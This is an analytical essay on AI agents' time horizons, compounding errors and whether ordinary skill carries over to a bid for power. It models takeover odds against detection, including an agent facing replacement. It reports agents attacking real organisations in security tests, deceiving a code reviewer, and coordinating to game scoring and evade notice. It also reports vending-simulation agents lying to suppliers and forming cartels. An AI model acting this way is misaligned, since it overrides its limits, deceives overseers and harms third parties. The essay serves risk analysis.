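METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. They have clear instructions, a program can score them, and they don't involve other people. In METR's original research, agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that agents' performance also dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so they supply much of the foresight, as they do in the arrangements for splitting up long work.

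A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gave figures for tasks that researchers had delegated to agents. When a task would have taken a person two to four hours, agents completed it without help 46% of the time, up from 23% in March. If an agent succeeds 46% of the time at tasks of about three hours, its 50% time horizon for that work is a little under three hours, which is much less than a work week.

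The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a trained model). Knowing that a job takes three hours is therefore not enough for an engineer to decide whether to give it to an agent. OpenAI evidently still thinks agents are worth a lot, since its heaviest users run up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day.

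METR's figures and OpenAI's may differ partly because they compare agents with different people. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a newcomer, whereas a researcher at OpenAI may have worked on the same code for two years and could finish in three hours what would take a newcomer two days. Agents are more like newcomers, so part of the gap may reflect what experienced staff know about their own projects. Giving agents better notes and longer memories might reduce it.

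### Naam's argument that the graphs mislead

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that such data refute the best-known forecasts. He compares the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google found in their own work with those expected from METR's method. Because METR hadn't measured all the relevant models, Naam uses horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the same models, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

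The ratios are larger still for the best model available on 1 September 2026. The index implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. The gap with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development, is also growing.

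Naam responds to three objections. The first is that the Epoch index might not be the best basis for comparison. This objection is serious because the index has no built-in connection to human time, and an error in converting it would affect every ratio. METR's newer figures avoid the conversion. Dividing a work week by the roughly three hours implied by OpenAI's 46% gives a ratio of about fifteen, still very large but much smaller than 133. However, this comparison uses a 50% success rate, while Naam's uses 80%.

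Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, but that couldn't explain why OpenAI's own models do much better on METR's tasks than on OpenAI's work. Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and it redacted the most informative evidence from a METR study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Naam calls this irresponsible, and it means nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company is far ahead.

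People at a company sometimes ask an agent to do something impossible, such as fixing a fault in another firm's software. METR tries to leave out such tasks, and for most of the rest it knows that a person has succeeded. A small share of impossible tasks can drastically shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, and an agent's results on the others follow GPT-5's curve, the agent must succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of all tasks. Its 80% horizon then falls from 25 minutes to less than 5, while its 50% horizon falls only from 137 minutes to about 88.

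This could account for a good part of the ratios that Naam calculates, though probably not all of a thirtyfold difference. It also suggests that the 80% horizon is a poor summary of messy work. OpenAI's figures seem to show success falling rather slowly with length, from 80% at about 12 minutes to 46% at about three hours. These jobs may often be hard for reasons other than their length. Similarly, Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues in which the time a task took humans only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of paid work.

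Naam's conclusion about the rate of progress is less secure than the one about the present level. If GPT-5's curve is a fair guide to how success depends on task length, the rise from 23% to 46% means that the horizon for this work became three to four times as long in about eight months. That is a doubling about every four months, not much slower than METR's. A flatter curve would imply even faster growth. The calculation assumes that researchers delegated similar tasks in March and in the autumn. If they had learned to choose tasks that suit the agents, some of the improvement would come from their choice of tasks rather than from better agents.

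Naam rightly warns against treating METR's figure as the length of job one can safely hand to an agent. An agent with a work-week horizon on METR's tasks may fail at half of the three-hour jobs in an office. Such failures would not show that its abilities have stopped growing, and the forecasts could be right about the direction but several years too early.

### Where judgment gets no quick answer

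The way developers train agents may explain the differences between kinds of work. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check many attempts quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy and developers have concentrated their efforts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose answers are harder to check.

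METR's November update included tasks of this other kind. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models scored the arguments worse than people did, and that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful.

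The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached a level in designing tests that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". A design that clears the bar would presumably be useful, unless the bar is low. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish. A researcher can score ten thousand programs overnight, but has to read each proposed test and judge whether it would reveal anything.

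Agents can do many long tasks if someone can state the goal exactly and check the result. Cotra thought in March that they already had horizons of more than 100 hours on some extremely well-specified software tasks. They would probably do well at the month-long translation of an accounting program, where the new program can be compared with the old one. They are less reliable at jobs that take only a few hours but require familiarity with a particular company. They are weakest at deciding what is worth doing, such as choosing a new research direction.

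Strategy depends heavily on this last ability. Someone planning a firm's next ten years, or a bid for power, has to choose between plans long before seeing the results, and no program will score the choice. The present gap gives some support to Barak and Edelman's view that training becomes much less effective as feedback gets slower and scarcer. It also supports the idea that agents become very useful before they become good strategists, because they already do a week's worth of programming, but people at OpenAI still decide what to research.

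This is reassuring only to the extent that METR's tasks resemble strategy. Marking a philosophical argument takes careful reading, but it doesn't involve acting on the conclusion, finding out a month later that it was wrong and changing course. An agent could be poor at that kind of marking and still be good at strategy. Strategy also has many parts whose success is easy to check, such as breaking into a server or making money on an investment by Friday. An agent that was bad at choosing a direction could still be very good at pursuing one it got from a person or from one of the many books on how people have gained power.

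The gap also does not separate useful work from the pursuit of power. Deciding which experiments deserve a year of effort is among the most valuable things a researcher does, and it takes much the same judgment as choosing which alliance or market to spend a year on. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would still work under human supervision. To do so, it will probably have to train agents to make better decisions when they learn the results late or never, and it would be surprising if this improved only their decisions about research.

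## How costly a single mistake is in each kind of plan

An agent with good judgment about what to pursue can still make mistakes in carrying out its plan, and a long plan gives it many chances to do so. People can correct most mistakes in ordinary work, but a single mistake may end an attempt to take power. If so, an agent could be reliable enough to be very useful but far too unreliable to take over.

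The arithmetic that makes long tasks hard to learn also favors this view. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 100 steps in only 37% of its attempts, though at 99.9% it finishes them in 90%. If *p* is its accuracy on each step, its chance of a perfect run falls to *s* after about

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

steps. For an even chance of a perfect run, *H* is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula and point out that it also works in the agent's favor. A gain of less than one percentage point per step would hardly show on a test of short questions, but it makes the job the agent can finish ten times as long.

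### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025) applied the same idea to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The agent's 50% time horizon is then like a radioactive half-life. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting through one day's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through two days' work.

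The time horizon at any other success rate *p* follows from the 50% one:

*T*(*p*) = *T*(50%) × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours (a week's work) therefore has an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. If a bid for power took a month of human work (167 hours) and allowed no failures, the agent would succeed about 6% of the time.

These figures don't describe a lasting barrier, even though they make today's agents look harmless. In Ord's model, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. Ord estimated this delay at about four years, using METR's original doubling time of seven months. With the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's latest measurements, the delay would be less than two years.

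### Whether the error rate is constant

A constant error rate implies an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long.

Repeated runs fit the model even less well. If failures were spread evenly over the minutes of every task, GPT-5 would have a 1 in 64 chance of solving a task at its horizon in all six of METR's runs. Yet METR found that it always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. Tasks that take people equally long evidently differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. This matters because a takeover is one particular task, not an average of many. Being more careful at each step won't help if a takeover resembles the tasks an agent always fails, and 6% is much too low if it resembles the ones the agent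 always solves.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A more flexible curve had persuaded him that agents fail less often per minute as a task goes on. It gives the chance of completing a task of length *t* as

exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

where *λ* sets the overall scale. The error rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls during the task if *k* is below 1. Estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The last row uses METR's own curve and assumes that success falls with length as it did for GPT-5.

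| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of finishing a 200-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 3% |
| Falling error rate (*k* = 0.6) | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 16% |
| METR's curve | 7 hours | 9 minutes | 21% |

A falling error rate makes the agent less reliable on short tasks but more likely to succeed at very long ones. Someone who used Ord's original model to assess a long bid for power could therefore underestimate its chance of success by a factor of five or more.

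The data don't show which curve is right, and Ord now calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR (2026) estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, but its whole suite had 228 in January. Nearly all the tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

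The curve can fall even if an agent doesn't become more reliable during a task. Suppose it fails 10% of the time in each hour of a hard task and 1% in each hour of an easy one, and half the tasks are hard. At the start, its average failure rate is 5.5% an hour. After twenty hours, it has failed most of the hard tasks, so the average among the remaining runs is about 2.2% an hour, although neither rate has changed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of this kind can always produce the falling curve, so the curve alone can't show whether agents improve during a task. Differences between tasks also affect the horizons. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that published 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten.

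Zhao also looked for a falling rate in repeated runs of the same tasks and found no clear evidence of one. For several of the strongest models, the estimates suggested a rising rate. But these estimates assume that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao's experiments show that this can be false.

In these experiments, a small open model worked through chains of simple sums in which each answer fed into the next. It did each of 100 24-step chains eight times alone and eight times as the first half of a 48-step chain. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more followed. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. When Zhao gave it the correct halfway value and set the second half as a new task, the model's error rate fell back to about that of a short task.

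This supports splitting long work into short, checked steps, because starting afresh from a correct value makes the next steps easier. An agent working secretly against its overseers could also split up its plan, but it would have to check the intermediate results itself.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they can't plan them or because they make mistakes while carrying them out, so they supplied the plan. Each model received a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model was given one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they couldn't reason before answering, even the best model in the first group, which had 32 billion parameters, was more likely than not to have made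 a mistake within 15 turns.

The researchers then inserted wrong answers into the record of each model's earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model got the hundredth turn wrong. Making the models larger fixed most of their problems with long records, but past errors still caused new ones. Models trained to reason before they answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

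In another test, researchers gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini about one in 540. So both were more than 99.8% accurate at each step, but GPT-5 could add up a list 18 times as long as Gemini could.

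This task has no opponent, and there is only one correct next step. Sinha and colleagues say that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real jobs. They also give models no credit for correcting their own mistakes, although how often agents do this greatly affects how often they succeed. An agent with a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps finishes 37% of its attempts if it repairs no mistakes, and 61% if it repairs half of them in time.

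Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and office programs. The agents corrected 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. Agents did worse in two other studies. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science. Agents solved the task after their first mistake in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), agents resumed their own failed runs on long office tasks. GPT 5.5 recovered in 21.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 23.7%.

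These figures measure different things. Duan and colleagues count an error as repaired even if the agent later fails the task, and *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* covers only runs that had already gone badly. Recovery also depends on the kind of mistake. An agent that types into the wrong box soon sees the text in the wrong place. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that programming agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment gave them so much feedback. But *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* finds that long jobs mostly fail because of bad decisions that produce no error message.

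In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Reasoning before each answer may stop a model from imitating its own errors, as in the running-total experiment, but it doesn't restore a file the agent has already damaged.

A bid for power would include many decisions whose results come late. The agent's opponents wouldn't point out its mistakes the way error messages do in programming, and if they began to suspect the agent, they would have good reason to hide their suspicion. So an agent's success at correcting itself in programming probably overstates how well it would correct itself in a bid for power.

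However, an agent can also check a step before taking it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that solved a puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. The system broke the puzzle into the smallest possible parts and had several model calls vote on each. Suppose nine calls each choose wrongly 1% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority is then wrong about once in 80 million votes, so a million steps would all succeed about 99% of the time.

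The puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi, in which fixed rules determine the best move. An agent planning against people could hold the same kind of vote, but voting protects against careless mistakes far better than against ignorance, and all nine copies might share the same wrong belief about what those people will do.

### Scattered failures and consistent ones

Voting and repeated attempts help most when an agent's errors vary from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much they do. They usually gave a model the same problem at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

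error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it always picks the same wrong answer, and mostly variance if it picks a different wrong answer each time. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the scattered share of their error. This was true even among attempts at the same problem, so it wasn't only because harder problems take longer. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones, but on the hardest questions they tended to be more scattered, though that trend was noisy.

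Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If they are right, long attempts to gain power should often fail even if no one intervenes.

But their measure is the share of a model's error that is scattered, which can rise even as the amount of scattered error falls. Suppose an older model has an error of 0.40, half of it scattered, and a newer one has an error of 0.10, four-fifths of it scattered. The newer model counts as more incoherent, but its scattered error is only 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the older model, so it would be better at carrying out a long plan. The problems also had clear right answers, and the researchers didn't think the models' training had rewarded wrong ones. The experiments therefore show how models fail when they try to do what people want, and are weaker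 evidence about an agent that has learned to pursue a different goal.

Scattered errors do much less harm in useful work than in a bid for power. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers to a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, but they consider this impractical for actions in the world, because one usually can't return to the starting point. A software firm often can, by letting an agent try a repair several times on separate copies of a program and keeping the best version. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to choose among an agent's runs, which raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on one set of computer tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of programming tasks.

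Retrying can't fix every failure, because some tasks may be beyond the agent. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of success on each try at every task, five tries would give it a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If it instead always solved a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and had a 50% chance on each try at the rest, five tries would raise its overall success rate only from 50% to about 66%.

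### Forgiving work and unforgiving work

The agent that repairs the bank's payment system can undo a bad fix by restoring yesterday's version. But if people catch an agent trying to take control of the bank's computers, it can't undo their discovery. They may switch it off, retrain it, search for its copies and warn other firms. So the two agents could make the same number of mistakes and have very different chances of succeeding.

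But a single mistake can do serious damage in plenty of useful work too. One agent in Rahman and colleagues' data ran out of disk space while building a program and cleared a large directory. It finished the job and got full marks, but it had deleted the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database against its instructions. They tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. METR notes that some jobs aren't worth automating below a 98% success rate. The American aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

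An agent that could meet the aviation standard across a wide range of work might well be dependable enough for a bid for power, so the argument from mistakes is weakest for the most demanding jobs. It is stronger for the large amount of work where a single mistake does little damage mainly because people keep backups, try out changes on a copy and approve anything irreversible.

### When nobody stops a failed attempt

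A failure in a bid for power ends the agent's chances only if people notice it and stop the agent from trying again.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance *q*, and people catch and stop a failed one with chance *c*. If they don't, the agent tries again under the same conditions. Its chance of eventual success, *P*, is the chance that it succeeds now plus the chance that it fails unnoticed and succeeds later:

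*P* = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)*P*

which gives

*P* = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*c*)

An agent with only a 1% chance per attempt would do as follows.

| Chance that people catch and stop a failure (*c*) | Eventual success | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 9 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 50 |

The agent is equally unskilled in all three rows, and only the people watching it differ. The formula also describes ordinary work if *c* stands for the chance that a failure ends the project. If a programming agent succeeds on half its attempts and only 1% of its failures end the project, it eventually succeeds in 99% of cases. On this account, the effect of a mistake differs between the two kinds of plan mostly because *c* differs.

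Something similar holds within a single attempt. Suppose a secret plan has 200 steps and a 1% chance of error at each step, like the job that reviewers checked, but an error ruins the plan only if people notice it. The agent succeeds 13% of the time if people notice every error and 82% of the time if they notice one in ten. In the ordinary job, by contrast, detecting an error usually saved the work.

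The formula may overstate the value of repeated attempts, because it assumes that each one has the same independent chance of success. METR's repeated runs suggest that agents often fail the same task every time. If a 1% chance of success means a 1% chance that the agent can do the task at all, fifty attempts are hardly better than one. Some failures also do lasting damage to the plan even if nobody traces them to the agent, for example by leading a firm to change its passwords. On the other hand, an agent that remembers its failures could learn from them, which would raise *q*.

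An agent that is caught may try again. As with Cotra's Alex, punishment may only teach it to wait for a better opportunity. If people respond to a failure by retraining the agent and putting it back to work, *c* is lower than their rate of detection suggests. How often people notice misconduct is an empirical question, but keeping good records and investigating small irregularities can raise *c* without making the agent less capable.

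A high *c* should also discourage an agent from trying, but only if it has something to lose. Carlsmith's comparison of an attempt with the best alternative implies that an attempt is worthwhile when the agent's estimated chance of success exceeds

(*N* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

where *N* is the value of not trying, *F* of failing and *S* of succeeding. Suppose success is worth 100 to the agent and failure nothing. If carrying on as before is worth 60, it needs better than a 60% chance. If its developers are about to replace it with a model that has different goals, carrying on may be worth only 0.5, and a chance of 1% is enough. Such an agent might make an attempt that is very likely to fail, so its poor odds don't guarantee that it will behave.

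One desperate agent with a 1% chance of succeeding would probably fail and give people a useful warning. If a hundred such agents tried independently and nobody acted on the early failures, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. If they tried one after another and people responded to the first failure by restraining all the others, the chance would stay at 1%.

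## Whether skill at ordinary work carries over to work against opponents

These calculations took an agent's chance of success per attempt as given, but that chance depends on how well the agent does against people trying to beat it. Most measurements of AI agents come from tasks without such people. METR's tasks don't involve anyone else, so in principle an agent could have a long time horizon and still be helpless against a clever opponent.

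An agent seeking power has to cope with opponents, which means succeeding even when they change what they do in response to its moves. It usually also has to stay unnoticed for a long time. These two abilities are easy to confuse, but an agent can have one without needing the other. For example, a chess player copes with an opponent in full view, and a bookkeeper who steals from a firm that never checks its accounts may stay unnoticed for years without outwitting anybody.

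A negotiation against a very good opponent can be over in an afternoon, but an agent that has to stay unnoticed is less likely to succeed the longer it must do so. If it has a 1% chance of attracting attention each day, it gets through a week unnoticed 93% of the time and through a year less than 3% of the time.

### Paid work that has opponents

Plenty of paid work already involves opponents. Firms hire security testers to break into their systems while the firms' own staff try to keep them out. Buyers haggle with suppliers, and traders make money partly by guessing what other traders will do. AI companies want their models to be used for this work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark of 206 tasks from the eleven fields in which they expect the most capable models to be most useful, including cybersecurity, law and quantitative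 trading (buying and selling by mathematical rules). Anyone who argues that useful work doesn't take dangerous planning therefore can't rely on useful work being free of opponents.

Some of this work involves hiding. A security tester may spend weeks trying not to alert the client's staff, and a trader with a lot to sell tries not to show it. But someone at the client firm knows about the test, and the contract sets its end date. Ordinary jobs rarely require workers to deceive their own employer for months. This difference is much narrower than the one between useful work and work against opponents. It may also be a difference in willingness more than in skill, since an agent that can hide from a client's security staff can probably hide from its developer's too.

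### A year with a vending machine

Simulated businesses test agents for longer than most benchmarks do. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500, runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end. It has to find and negotiate with suppliers, order stock and set prices. A run takes many millions of tokens, and some suppliers are adversarial (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). In a second version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and compete for customers.

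Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the results as of September. The solo figures are averages over six runs. Only three models have Arena figures, which are averages over four games between them.

| Model | Final balance alone | Final balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | |
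| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All five models multiplied their money many times over, even though some suppliers tried to cheat them. But the designers estimate that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times what the best model ended with.

The three models in the Arena ended with 12% to 27% less than they had made alone. This drop doesn't measure how much an opponent's tactics reduce an agent's earnings, because machines that share customers would earn less even if no agent tried to outwit another. The models' ranking is more informative. GPT-6 Sol did best alone and won three of the four games, as one would expect if ordinary business skill carried over. But Grok 4.7 made about $1,300 more than Opus 5.5 when each worked alone and slightly less in the Arena, and three models are too few to establish a pattern. A better test would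 have the same agent run the same shop twice, once with honest suppliers and once with dishonest ones.

Andon Labs found that none of the three models colluded with each other, but all deceived suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Claude Opus 5 had earlier broken 11 truces with competing agents, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 joined price cartels and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies.

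Fable 5's plan to create a dependent rival is a small example of power acquisition. It takes some foresight, because it brings a benefit only after the rival has come to rely on the supplies. The plan also served the assigned task, which was to make as much money as possible within the year, and nothing suggests that the plan had any other purpose.

Scores in such contests depend on what an agent is willing to do as well as on its skill. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors, apparently gave up their deceptive tricks, and made less money. It also coped poorly with adversarial agents, so it isn't clear how much of the lost income was due to its honesty. An agent that refuses to lie to suppliers may understand them just as well as one that lies. A low score against opponents is therefore weak evidence that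 an agent couldn't beat them, because a change in its training could remove its scruples without reducing its understanding.

### Project Vend

Real customers are more inventive than simulated ones. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it managed stock and prices and tried to avoid bankruptcy. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their cost.

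In a second phase, newer models had better tools, such as customer-tracking software, and the business spread to New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but The Decoder notes that manipulation by people remained a serious problem. If skill at running a shop carried over fully to dealing with people trying to cheat it, the manipulation problem should have faded along with the losses.

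This evidence is limited in two ways. Some of the improvement came from changes to the setup, such as adding a customer database, which does not make an agent a better judge of character. Claudius also ran on models trained to be helpful, and its customers worked at an AI company and knew what kind of system they were teasing. They may have exploited its tendency to please more than any failure to understand them. An agent seeking power would not try to please its opponents in this way.

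Project Vend also put the agent in the position of the victim. An agent that is easy to fool can still be good at fooling others. Over a long contest, though, it would need to be good at both deceiving opponents and detecting deception, since its opponents would try to mislead it as well.

### The British test of July 2026

Twice in July 2026, agents in security tests attacked real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes the smaller case. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in about one in five of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst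 case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it.

The conduct lasted from 25 to 28 July, and most of it was one sustained effort by one agent. AISI concludes that the agent was trying to solve the challenge it was set. In some runs, faulty instructions had led it to believe that no permitted solution existed, but it behaved the same way in others where it had everything it needed. On 28 July, a general security monitoring system that wasn't built to watch the tests flagged unusual data leaving one of the machines, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

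If we treat this as a contest between the agent and an opponent, the agent lost. The code reviewer rejected its code without any warning that an AI system was behind it. AISI found no resulting harm but judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

Anthropic has described four other incidents in which Claude got into real systems during security tests. Each time, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and the search found no others as serious. So this kind of conduct seems rare, at least in forms that Claude would recognise as serious.

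### The attack on Hugging Face

The larger incident began in OpenAI's own tests, in which tens of thousands of agents worked on security tasks, some of them impossible. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

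The message board dates from 8 July, and the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI reports that agents were still getting deeper into its own systems on 19 July, and that agents in training began leaving each other messages in May.

The attack mostly served the assigned tasks, or rather the marks for them. Agents with impossible tasks wanted to fool the program that would score their work, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time:

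| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| A broader interest in infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The result in the third row is close to what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. Two-thirds of these agents wanted access that would be useful beyond their immediate purpose, though their goals apparently extended only to the end of the test. Their short goal horizon didn't remove the reason to acquire power, because they could gain and use it within a day or two.

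The behavior in the last row goes beyond the assigned task. Some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scoring worked. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this in the test, although one researcher there told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Still, the group was helping its members pass a test and wasn't working towards anything that would outlast it.

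Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but most carried on. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. An alert drew OpenAI's attention to one of its tests on 19 July, and OpenAI connected that test to the incident on 20 July, twelve days after the first message on the board.

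OpenAI had missed earlier chances. On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity, which staff linked to the same kind of test but decided not to stop. The agents then generated so much traffic that an internal service broke down on 4 July. OpenAI took that service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that the incident responders hadn't grasped the significance of the messages.

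The agents often tried to hide their cheating from the scoring program, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents thought about hiding from people. The agents remained undiscovered mainly because nobody had put the warnings together, so staying unnoticed took very little skill in this case.

### How much carried over

Neither incident cleanly tests whether skill at ordinary work carries over to work against opponents. The agents' assigned job was to break into computers, so in attacking Hugging Face they used the skill that the test was supposed to measure. The attack showed that skill against practice targets can carry over to a company with real defences, but that is a smaller change of task than going from repairing a bank's payment system to seizing control of the bank.

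The work that agents did without being assigned it is more informative. In the British challenge, the agent tried to deceive a reviewer and failed. In OpenAI's test, agents organised hundreds of other agents surprisingly well. The agent that started the message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more time left. The newcomer then assigned work to other agents, which passed some of it on. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. An operation lasting several days against a real opponent therefore didn't require any one agent to plan all of it.

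The same group had poor judgment about what was worth doing. It worked out within hours how to produce the right answers to the tasks. But the agents believed that the scoring program would read their records and disqualify them for cheating, so hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such program, and that the agents could have had perfect marks by handing in the answers. This resembles the weakness that METR found when it asked models to design tests and judge arguments, although the agents' poor judgment did not protect Hugging Face.

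The attack on Hugging Face was also fragile. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main organisers, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group had shut them down. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. But Wijk and colleagues report that by 13 July these agents had gone back to attacking one of OpenAI's own services and had obtained administrator credentials for it.

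These findings are unusually uncertain. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine over a thousand very long records, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies from the agents but say they might have missed some.

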